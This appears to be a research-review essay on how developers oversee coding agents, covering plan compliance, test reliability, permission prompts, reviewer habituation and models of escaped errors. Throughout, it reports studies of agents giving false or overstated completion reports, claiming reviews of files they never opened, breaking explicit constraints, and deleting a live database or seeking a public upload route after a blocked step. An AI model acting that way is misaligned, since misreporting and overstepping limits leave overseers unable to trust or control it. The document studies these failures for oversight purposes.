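- Co-planning means working out the approach with the agent. Participants drafted plans with it, split large jobs into small ones, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves.
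- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in. Participants rarely did this, and most never looked closely at its reasoning.
- Post hoc review means checking the result. Participants talked about this most.

The researchers asked what people did before, during and after the agent's work, so the division partly reflects their questions. They suspect that participants monitored so little because the tasks they delegated were small and agents finished them quickly. Participants relied on signs such as an unusually long run instead of watching the agent work. One said that after half an hour or an hour an agent would start "doing random things" nobody had asked for. Another had seen agents make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently. A third estimated that 10% of the time, agents gave a wrong explanation of why they had done something,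 and were just as confident as when they were right.

Review took more effort. One participant read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewers found the code hard to follow because they hadn't written it, and whenever an agent fixed something, they felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed other parts. To keep up, they used four rules of thumb. They treated the plan as a substitute for the work, passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and a glance as enough review, and they thought it reasonable to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas.

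Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these rules as necessary adaptations to a workload that no one could check in full. That seems fair, but interviews can't show how often developers miss an error when they follow the rules. Other researchers have since measured much of what developers assume when they rely on them.

### Reading the plan instead of the work

One participant said, "I just look at the plan," and didn't care what the agent did in between. This works only if agents follow their plans. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix real bugs from open-source projects. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

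The researchers scored each run on the share of phases it included, the share it took in the right order, and how closely it kept to phases in the plan, then took the geometric mean of the three scores. For example, an agent that finds the code, patches it and submits it without testing scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for a combined score of (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

Each model departed from the plan differently. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, but frequently left out phases or changed their order. On a harder set of bugs, compliance was 13% lower on average. Liu and colleagues suspected that a plan loses influence as a session fills up with files and error messages. When they repeated the plan every five steps, the agents fixed more bugs.

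Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake. Some agents fixed a bug only when they weren't told to reproduce it first, because when they were, they wrote faulty tests and got stuck on them. The plans were also general workflows, less specific than a developer's plan for a particular change would be. None of the four models is among today's strongest.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of these episodes, the agent had violated an explicit constraint. A developer who has approved an agent's plan therefore still has to check what the agent did.

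### Treating passing tests as proof

Test results are quicker to read than code, and one participant thought developers could eventually stop reading the code, provided people took full responsibility for the tests. Much of the evidence on judging an agent's work by test results comes from SWE-bench Verified, which researchers use to compare agents on 500 programming problems from real software projects. The projects' own developers wrote the tests.

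In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) retested 11,041 patches that had passed these tests, all from the thirty highest-ranked agents. They generated new tests for code that the original tests had missed, then added more to catch patches that were plausible but deliberately wrong. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one problem, a program had to give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches passed without converting other passwords, such as numbers, into text.

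Stronger tests can also be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 problems because they required behaviour specific to the reference solution. An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), estimated from a hand-checked sample that 11% of passing patches were incorrect. So between one in ten and one in five passing patches on this benchmark were probably wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some have tests that require details missing from the instructions, and others have tests that incomplete fixes can pass.

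Four maintainers in METR's study applied a higher standard when they reviewed 296 pull requests by agents, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed human changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR concluded that maintainers would not merge about half of the agents' pull requests that passed tests. Some of the rejections concerned only style or code quality, so this figure is not an error rate. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments.

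On a real team, the agent often writes the tests as well. A common check is that these tests fail before the fix and pass after it. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that tests can meet this standard and still accept an incorrect patch or reject a correct one.

The rule is therefore safest when someone who knows what the code is for has decided what the tests should expect. This condition is hard to meet. A test that protected the shop's subscribers would have to include a paying customer who never logs in, and anyone who thought of that test would already have noticed the problem.

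### Glancing at the result

A glance is good for noticing what is plainly missing or out of place. One participant looked over the names of new methods for any that seemed unnecessary, and another checked that an analysis hadn't skipped an important file. But participants also skimmed the agent's own summaries and reasoning. One was satisfied when the changes matched the agent's stated reasons, though changes can match those reasons and still be wrong.

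These summaries are often unreliable. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against records of the agents' actions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also analysed 339 such claims that agents had admitted to after a user challenged them, and 69% overstated how much the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The details in its report were accurate, but it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request never received it.

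Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models to see whether agents opened every file they were asked to review. In 68% of runs they did not. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final response or did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are probably too high for ordinary work. Yang and colleagues' figure is a better guide to ordinary work, although it comes from developers who chose to share their sessions.

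Agents seem more reliable when they report failure. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that the record contradicted, and in all nine the agent claimed completion. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a developer glancing at a report would do better to believe an agent that admits a problem and check one that claims success. Checking the claim against the record of the agent's actions takes longer than a glance.

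Developers can't count on agents to correct themselves. Agents fixed the problem without prompting in only 3% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues could see resolved. Developers' objections per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them were about inaccurate reports. As agents get better at writing code, more of the remaining problems may be in their reports, which busy people skim.

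### Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory

One of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. This developer had read every line and said "they looked legit", but reading every line doesn't help much if the reader can't tell correct code from code that only looks correct. Another developer usually trusted the model when it used an unfamiliar library. Trusting the agent with unfamiliar code can be sensible if a mistake would show up quickly and do little harm, as in a prototype, or if an expert will look at the code later. Otherwise it is risky, because people are relying on the agent most where they are least able to notice its errors.

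A third participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence when agents tend to make the same mistakes, and the 25 patches that all left out the same password conversion suggest that they often do. Two agents given the same prompt also receive the same ambiguities.

### When agents ask and when they guess

Agents also have to predict what developers want. Tang and colleagues found that the agent had misread the developer's intention in 27% of the episodes, and in 44% of those the developer's request had left out something important. One developer asked for a list to be divided into pages and wanted page numbers, but the agent made the list scroll endlessly. These figures include only misreadings that a developer noticed and objected to, so they leave out the unnoticed ones, which matter most for oversight.

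Participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study found it hard to know how much detail to give agents. One told agents to write in Python even where that seemed obvious. Another gave the example of asking for a program that plans a trip from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may build exactly that, whereas an experienced programmer would let the user choose how long to stop.

An agent could close such gaps by asking questions. It may already ask for approval before running a command, but that approval doesn't show whether it has understood the job. However, *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of incomplete software requests, warns that unnecessary questions can waste people's effort without improving the result.

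One method, ClarifyGPT, has a model write several programs from the same request and asks about differences in their behavior. According to *CONTRA* (2026), it asks many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA* proposes a way to filter them out. With the same underlying model, this method found more of the needed clarifications than Claude Code and another agent program, OpenHands, did. So widely used tools still fail to ask some necessary questions. Comparing programs might have exposed the ambiguity at the shop if one version had deleted the subscribers and another had kept them. But if the model had interpreted "inactive" the same way in every version, the comparison would have shown no difference to ask about.

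Researchers have begun to build tests of this skill. *ClarEval* (2026) takes clear programming tasks and makes them ambiguous by leaving out information, removing constraints or replacing precise terms with vague ones. *SWE-Clar* (2026) has an agent ask a simulated client questions, and warns it that existing code is evidence of what the client wants but not proof. But both tell the agent to ask, so they measure how well it asks when reminded. A developer can add the same reminder to her request, but she still has to learn which gaps her agent tends to miss.

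## How people direct and stop an agent at work

A developer who expects her agent to misread the word "inactive" still needs a way to change what it does. This ability, called directability, includes setting limits before the agent starts, approving or refusing single actions, interrupting a run, redirecting the agent, and undoing what it has done. These acts happen at different times, and she has different information and a different amount of time for each, so doing one well doesn't make up for being unable to do another.

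### Setting limits beforehand

Before the agent starts, the developer has all the time she wants, but she has to imagine what could go wrong. Many developers write limits into the plan. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers and then studied 102 Reddit threads. One developer on Reddit wrote a "change contract" listing the files the agent could change and what it must not touch. Another defined the end of the job in one line: a certain test passes and nothing outside a named file changes.

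Written limits work only if the agent follows them, and Voria and colleagues found that it often does not. Software can enforce limits more reliably. Besides a sandbox, a developer can use permission rules, which allow some commands and block others, and hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set points, such as after every edit. But enforced limits need upkeep. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxing is safe, but users have to configure it for each new capability.

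Users also write rules that are too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice permits nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

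An experiment suggests that people are bad at predicting which agent actions they would refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote a permission policy in advance and others approved actions step by step. In the first randomised sample of 94 people, the policy writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions that went beyond the task) than the step-by-step group. Only 16 of the 94 wrote policies, so the true gap could be from about 10 to 40 points.

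Developers can also limit an agent by giving it less to do at a time. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers and surveyed another 99. The 13 did little "vibing", which means trusting the AI's code without carefully reading it. They typically gave an agent about two steps per prompt. Two of them had plans of around 70 steps but never ran more than six at once. Nine, all working in their own fields, reviewed every change. These were single 45-minute sessions in 2025. Having a researcher watching probably encouraged careful work, and agents can now handle much longer jobs.

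Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers should deliberately choose how much an agent may do alone, whatever it is capable of. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and makes the decisions, while an observer only watches. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) applied the levels to products on the market and placed agents that operate web browsers at the top two levels. Some of these agents gave users no way to step in during a run.

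### Approving actions one at a time

When a command needs permission, the agent shows the developer the text of the command and waits for her answer. She can take as long as she likes, but the work stops in the meantime, and the text may not make clear what the command will do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. This example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of agents misusing files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to their files.

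People who see many permission prompts develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most commands are harmless, so even careful users would approve most prompts. Still, the higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people push back more when they can see what they are deciding.

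Anthropic also had a research vendor run a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for an automated check, which caught 89% of the same commands, and the testers had none of their own data at stake. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click through them from the start. These objections probably don't fully explain a refusal rate as low as 13.6%.

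Participants in the experiment on permission policies did better than Anthropic's testers. When they approved actions step by step, they refused about 60% of the overreaching ones, possibly because each participant saw seven such actions, while the testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones.

### Why reviewing the code doesn't cover the actions

Suppose the shop's agent has a deletion job to test and finds the password to the live customer database. It runs the job there and deletes real accounts. It then fixes a small bug and submits a tidy pull request. The reviewer can read every line without learning that the job ran, because the pull request contains only code and the damage is in the database. Agents have deleted real databases. In one such case, involving the company Replit, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that the agent issued several consequential commands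 without approval for each.

A reviewer examines a finished text and can come back to it the next day or show it to a colleague. But someone approving an agent's action has to predict its effect, often in the middle of other work.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked developers about both. In August and September 2026 they recruited participants through LinkedIn posts, referrals and Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, and offered six dollars. They received 583 submissions and kept 203, after removing 122 for reasons such as duplicate entries and failed attention checks, 251 for finishing too quickly, and seven after manual inspection. The strict screening may have excluded some honest answers, but the main results went in the same direction across recruitment channels. Half of the remaining respondents used agents daily, and 64% lived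 in the United States.

Of these 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% did this, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only about a hundred people in each group, the survey could have missed a moderate difference, but it doesn't support the idea that people who review code carefully also review commands carefully. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line listings of changes, less often approved four of the seven types without close review.

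A developer who lets an agent search the web freely but studies every destructive command would count towards the 64%, even though her habit is sensible. It is harder to excuse that about one in five often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, or that the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported less scrutiny than the rest for six of the seven types of action. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those aware of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and see more prompts.

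In the survey, developers who gave an agent more autonomy tended to review its actions less closely. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in 11 development activities with approval of the seven action types, and in 48 of the 77 combinations, more autonomy went with more approval without close review. These developers also did not use more safeguards. The correlations were weak to moderate, and the answers about autonomy and approval may both partly reflect a general willingness to let the agent work without interference.

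Autonomy also depended much more on the developer than on the type of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy ratings, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. Most of the rest was unexplained. So how closely anyone checks an agent's commands at the shop may depend largely on which developer is running it.

### Interrupting, and whether oversight is eroding

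An approval prompt stops the agent automatically, but otherwise a person has to notice a problem while the agent is working and interrupt it. The agent's work appears as a stream of reasoning, commands and file changes. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that coding agents produce text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent for errors. One had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the stream illegible, and one missed the end of runs "all the time" despite watching for it.

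The person overseeing an agent may also have very little time to step in. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), an analysis of Claude Code use, reports that the median turn (the time the agent works before it stops) lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Anthropic also found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users no longer check each step but watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong. If Anthropic is right, fewer manual approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight.

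The data also fit other readings. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's classification, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Others came because users had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The Decoder, a technology news site, played down the rise, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

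Data from outside the company suggest that people mostly correct an agent after it has finished. In the Claude Code sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. More often, they waited for the agent to finish and then told it what was wrong. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern when they adapted a framework that the engineer Thomas Sheridan had devised for people supervising autopilots and industrial robots. Sheridan's five stages were Plan, Teach, Monitor, Intervene and Learn. For coding agents, Park and colleagues used seven: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets. They dropped Intervene as a separate stage because developers mostly make corrections after Review. They also added Wait, during which one developer watched YouTube, because the developers insisted that waiting was different from monitoring.

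Whether this amounts to erosion depends on the kind of error. If an agent misunderstands a task, the signs build up over minutes, and a person who checks occasionally has a fair chance of noticing. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. A command that deletes customer records takes a second and finishes before anyone can interrupt it. Watching can't replace approval for actions like that, so a developer who stops reading approval prompts has lost a check unless something else replaces it.

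On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless users or administrators had chosen another setting. In this mode, a classifier replaces manual approval. It checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, and the agent then tries another way or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier does much better than a tired person, but it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the test. In ordinary use, the agent would have run those without asking anyone. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to running systems.

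### Redirecting the agent and undoing its work

A developer who sees a mistake can send the agent a correction while it runs, or stop it and start again from a new plan. After the work is finished, she can explain the problem in another prompt or fix the code by hand, which developers preferred when explaining would take longer than typing the change. By this point she usually knows what is wrong and is in no hurry, so the difficulty is how the agent responds to the correction. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that redirected agents often failed to recover, and a developer in Park and colleagues' threads described an agent that kept building on its own earlier assumptions through successive fixes.

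Refusing an action is an even weaker way to redirect an agent. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the limit behind the refusals. This matters because an agent's next approach may be unsafe. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it. Developers who refuse an action therefore do better to state the limit ("never touch the live database"), because just clicking "no" leaves the agent free to look for another way to get the same result.

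Undoing an agent's changes is the most forgiving way to correct it, because it works even when everyone noticed the error late. Programmers keep their code in version control, a system that stores earlier versions, and some of the developers in Huang and colleagues' study used it to roll back agents' changes. It shows exactly which lines will be restored. But version control restores only what somebody has saved in it, so it can't bring back unsaved work or rows in a database, and nothing can recall a password that has already reached an outside server.

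Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions taken by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and their permission prompts may look much like any others. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, so that she can focus on those she couldn't take back.

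### One person, many agents

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding sessions at once. The interviewees usually started another session because they were idle while waiting for an agent. Three sessions were typical, and one person had run as many as eight. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort. They discovered agents that had been waiting for an answer, and one person "couldn't even remember" what they had told the agent in another window.

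Running more sessions at once quickly reduces the attention a developer can give each one. Suppose she checks each session four times an hour and needs one minute per visit to remember what it is about. With three sessions, she spends 12 minutes an hour remembering and has 48 left for supervision, or 16 per session. With six, she spends 24 minutes remembering and has 36 left, or 6 per session. Doubling the sessions therefore cuts the attention for each by more than 60%. In general, each of *n* sessions gets 60/*n* − 4 minutes of supervision an hour, which falls to zero at 15 sessions. With six sessions and evenly spaced visits, each agent also works unseen for 12.5 minutes at a stretch, long enough for many turns of typical length.

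A better display can reduce these burdens. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that marks each session as running, finished or in need of attention, and tested it with 16 developers on short coding tasks. With the dashboard, the developers completed 63% more tasks per unit of time and supervised one more agent on average at their busiest. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The dashboard draws attention to questions, errors and stalls, which show up in the agent's activity. An agent that had misread "inactive" would not ask a question or hit an error, so its session would show as running and then as finished. The developer would have to inspect the work to find that the subscribers were gone.

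## How code review weakens as agent changes accumulate

A developer who runs six agent sessions at once may not notice that one of them has written a deletion job that counts paying subscribers as inactive. The job then goes to a colleague as a pull request, and her review is the team's next chance to catch the mistake. She may have a good chance of catching it soon after the team starts using agents, when she has time, doesn't yet know what to expect from the agent, and finds faults often enough to keep looking. By the three-hundredth pull request, she has less time for each one, nearly all the recent ones have been fine, and faults are rarer. Each of these changes makes her more likely to approve the deletion job.

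### More changes than people have time to read

Agents have made code much quicker to write, but people don't read it any faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 78% had seen more pull requests needing review, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant.

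Suppose a team spends 50 hours a week reviewing 100 pull requests, or 30 minutes on each. If the number rises to 300, each gets ten minutes unless the team hires reviewers or takes time from other work. Ten minutes may be enough to read every line of the deletion job, but probably not to find out what the shop means by "inactive".

A developer who submits an agent's work without working out the reasons behind it also leaves that task to the reviewer. Rahman and colleagues call the missing explanation, testing and ownership "reviewability debt". Of the 195 respondents who gave a substantive answer about how communication had changed, 38% described having to reconstruct the intent or context of AI-written changes.

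Reviewers save time by being selective about what they review. Two thirds of the respondents wanted an AI-written pull request to pass its automated tests before they would start reviewing it. About 65% were more likely to postpone or skip one if its description was vague and generic, and 51% if it was very large and not broken into parts. These criteria screen out careless submissions but not the deletion job, which is small, clearly described and passes its tests.

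### Why a good record lowers attention

In automation research, "complacency" means checking an automated system too little, and "automation bias" means giving too much weight to its advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and explained them by how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

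Most code reviewers also have their own code to write and, increasingly, their own agents to supervise. They can't ignore that work for long, but nothing about a pull request that looks fine prompts them to examine it closely. If most of an agent's changes have been fine, it's reasonable for reviewers to spend their attention elsewhere.

A reviewer can't easily tell when she has come to trust the agent too much, because an error she misses looks to her exactly like a correct change. Unless somebody traces a later failure back to the pull request, she counts the faulty change as another success for the agent. Similarly, testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many harmless ones.

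### Why rarer errors are easier to miss

Psychologists have studied how people miss rare targets by asking them to search a series of images for something such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. People miss a larger share of the targets when few of the images contain one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a task with rare targets, usually in 2% to 5% of images, to one with targets in about half the images. In some of the experiments it cites, rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30% or 40%.

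People wanted more evidence before reporting a target, a large shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but they did not become measurably worse at telling targets from other objects. The professionals in these experiments, radiologists and airport security officers, did not differ reliably from novices.

A simple model shows why even a perfectly rational reviewer would behave this way. Suppose that each change arouses some degree of suspicion, which varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For correct changes the average is 0, and for faulty ones it is *d*. The reviewer objects whenever her suspicion exceeds a threshold *t*. If a share *p* of changes is faulty, and she considers a missed error and a needless objection equally bad, she makes the fewest mistakes by setting

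*t* = *d*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d*.

When *d* = 2 and half of all changes are faulty, the best threshold is 1 and she misses 16% of the errors. If 10% are faulty, the threshold rises to 2.1 and she misses 54%. At 5%, it rises to 2.5 and she misses 68%. She misses more without being tired or careless, because when faults are rare, a moderately suspicious change is probably fine and objecting to it would usually be a mistake. In practice, a missed error often does more harm than a needless objection, and a reviewer who takes this into account will set a lower threshold.

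A reviewer may also miss an unusual fault because she is thinking about something else while it is on her screen. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute the missed rare targets mainly to wandering attention. If they are right, the rare-target effect overlaps with complacency.

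People also miss things in real work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

How much of this applies to code review is less clear. A reviewer can run the program or question its author, usually doesn't know what the fault will look like, and seldom learns straight away whether she was right. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger shift in experiments where people learned the answer after every image, so those experiments probably overstate the effect for reviewers. They also found that smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests publication bias.

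Agents' errors are also not yet very rare, as the retests of patches on SWE-bench Verified showed. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew by about 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage-point drop in how often targets appeared. On that estimate, reducing faulty changes from 10% to 5% would increase the shift by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

But a particular kind of fault can be much rarer than faults in general. Mitroff and Biggs analysed a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A reviewer at the shop may see a badly named variable every week and a misunderstood business term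 once a year. She could stay very good at catching bad names but lose the habit of looking for misunderstood terms.

### When better agents let more errors through

The number of errors that get past review depends on how many changes there are, how many of them are faulty, and how many faults reviewers catch:

escaped errors = changes × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, and 10% of them contain one error each. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors, so 4 escape. A better agent then submits 300 changes, and 5% of them contain one error each, but the reviewers are now busier and more trusting and catch only 30% of the errors, so 10.5 escape. These numbers are illustrative, as are the variations below.

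| Situation | Changes | Error rate | Share caught | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10% | 60% | 4 |
| Better agent, nothing else changes | 100 | 5% | 60% | 2 |
| Better agent, three times the changes | 300 | 5% | 60% | 6 |
| The same, with weaker review | 300 | 5% | 30% | 10.5 |
| Much better agent, with weaker review | 300 | 1% | 30% | 2.1 |

To find the general condition, let *N* be the number of changes, *e* the error rate and *c* the share caught, with 1 for the old agent and 2 for the new one. More errors escape with the better agent if *N*₂*e*₂(1 − *c*₂) is greater than *N*₁*e*₁(1 − *c*₁), which rearranges to

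(*N*₂/*N*₁) × (1 − *c*₂)/(1 − *c*₁) > *e*₁/*e*₂.

Even with a better agent, more errors escape review if the growth in changes, multiplied by the growth in the share of errors reviewers miss, exceeds the factor by which the error rate falls. In the example, changes triple and the share missed rises from 40% to 70%, a factor of 1.75. Together these multiply escaped errors by 5.25, and halving the error rate offsets only part of that increase. To keep escaped errors at 4, the new agent's error rate would have to fall to about 1.9%, or reviewers would have to catch 73% of errors at a 5% error rate, up from the 60% they caught when they had a third as many changes to read.

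Weaker review alone can increase the number of missed errors by only a limited factor. If reviewers used to miss 40% of errors, the share they miss can grow at most 2.5 times, to 100%. If the number of changes stays at 100, an agent with an error rate below 4% would let fewer errors through without review than the old agent did with it. The number of changes has no such limit, so a team that adopts a better agent and keeps its output steady has much less to worry about than one that triples its output.

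The catch rate can also fall from 60% to 30% without anyone becoming lazy. If reviewers find every error in the changes they read properly and none in the rest, they have to read 60 of 100 changes properly to catch 60% of the errors, and 90 of 300 to catch 30%. They would be reading 50% more changes properly than before and still catching a smaller share of the errors. They could do better by reading the riskiest changes, if they can tell which those are.

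The rational reviewer from the previous section, who never tires, would also let more errors through as the number of changes grows. She misses 5.4 faulty changes when there are 100 changes and 10% are faulty, and 10.2 when there are 300 and only 5% are faulty.

A team could easily overlook this because errors per change are going down. In the main example, the share of changes with an escaped error falls from 4% to 3.5%, while customers encounter more than twice as many errors. Whether the team is worse off depends on what it gained from the additional 200 changes and on how serious the errors are. The formula doesn't account for severity, so a misspelled button counts the same as a thousand deleted subscribers.

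### How 400 reviewers changed

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of weakening attention in real reviews. They used AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that agents submitted to public projects on GitHub, and selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. These people wrote 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025. Each review could approve the pull request, request changes, or only leave comments.

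The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten groups by experience. Between the earliest and latest groups, the share of reviews approving the change rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers also wrote less, with the average falling from 18.6 to 13.5 words per review.

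Yu and colleagues also compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second and found that approval rose only from 30.1% to 36.8%. This comparison is more reliable because every reviewer contributes to both halves, while the last of the ten groups may come mostly from the busiest reviewers. Only 52% of reviewers approved more often in the second half, while 28% approved less often and 20% did not change.

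The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 as reviewers became more approving. Yu and colleagues suggest that pull requests spent longer in the queue and less time under inspection, though the data can't separate waiting time from inspection time. Consistent with this explanation, 13% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they now review AI-written pull requests last.

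For comparison, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than people's (30.7% compared with 37.8%). By July, the approval rate for agents' changes had risen to 41.7%. The rate for people's changes had fallen to 29.1% by June and fell further to 22.2% in July, though the July figure is based on only 207 reviews. A general increase in leniency therefore doesn't explain the rise in approval of agents' changes.

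### Habituation or justified trust?

Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation under a growing workload explains their results better than justified trust alone. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust an agent would approve more of its changes but keep inspecting them just as closely. Instead, reviewers commented less, and the drop was largest among those whose approval rates rose most (a correlation of −0.56). Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points left 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with stable approval rates commented about as much as before.

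When the same reviewers approve more changes and comment less, they may be reading less carefully, but the agents' code may also have improved. Reviewers usually comment on a fault and withhold approval, and they approve without much comment when they find nothing wrong. Better code would therefore produce the same pattern even if everyone read as carefully as ever. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, and that all four agents they compared received updates during 2025.

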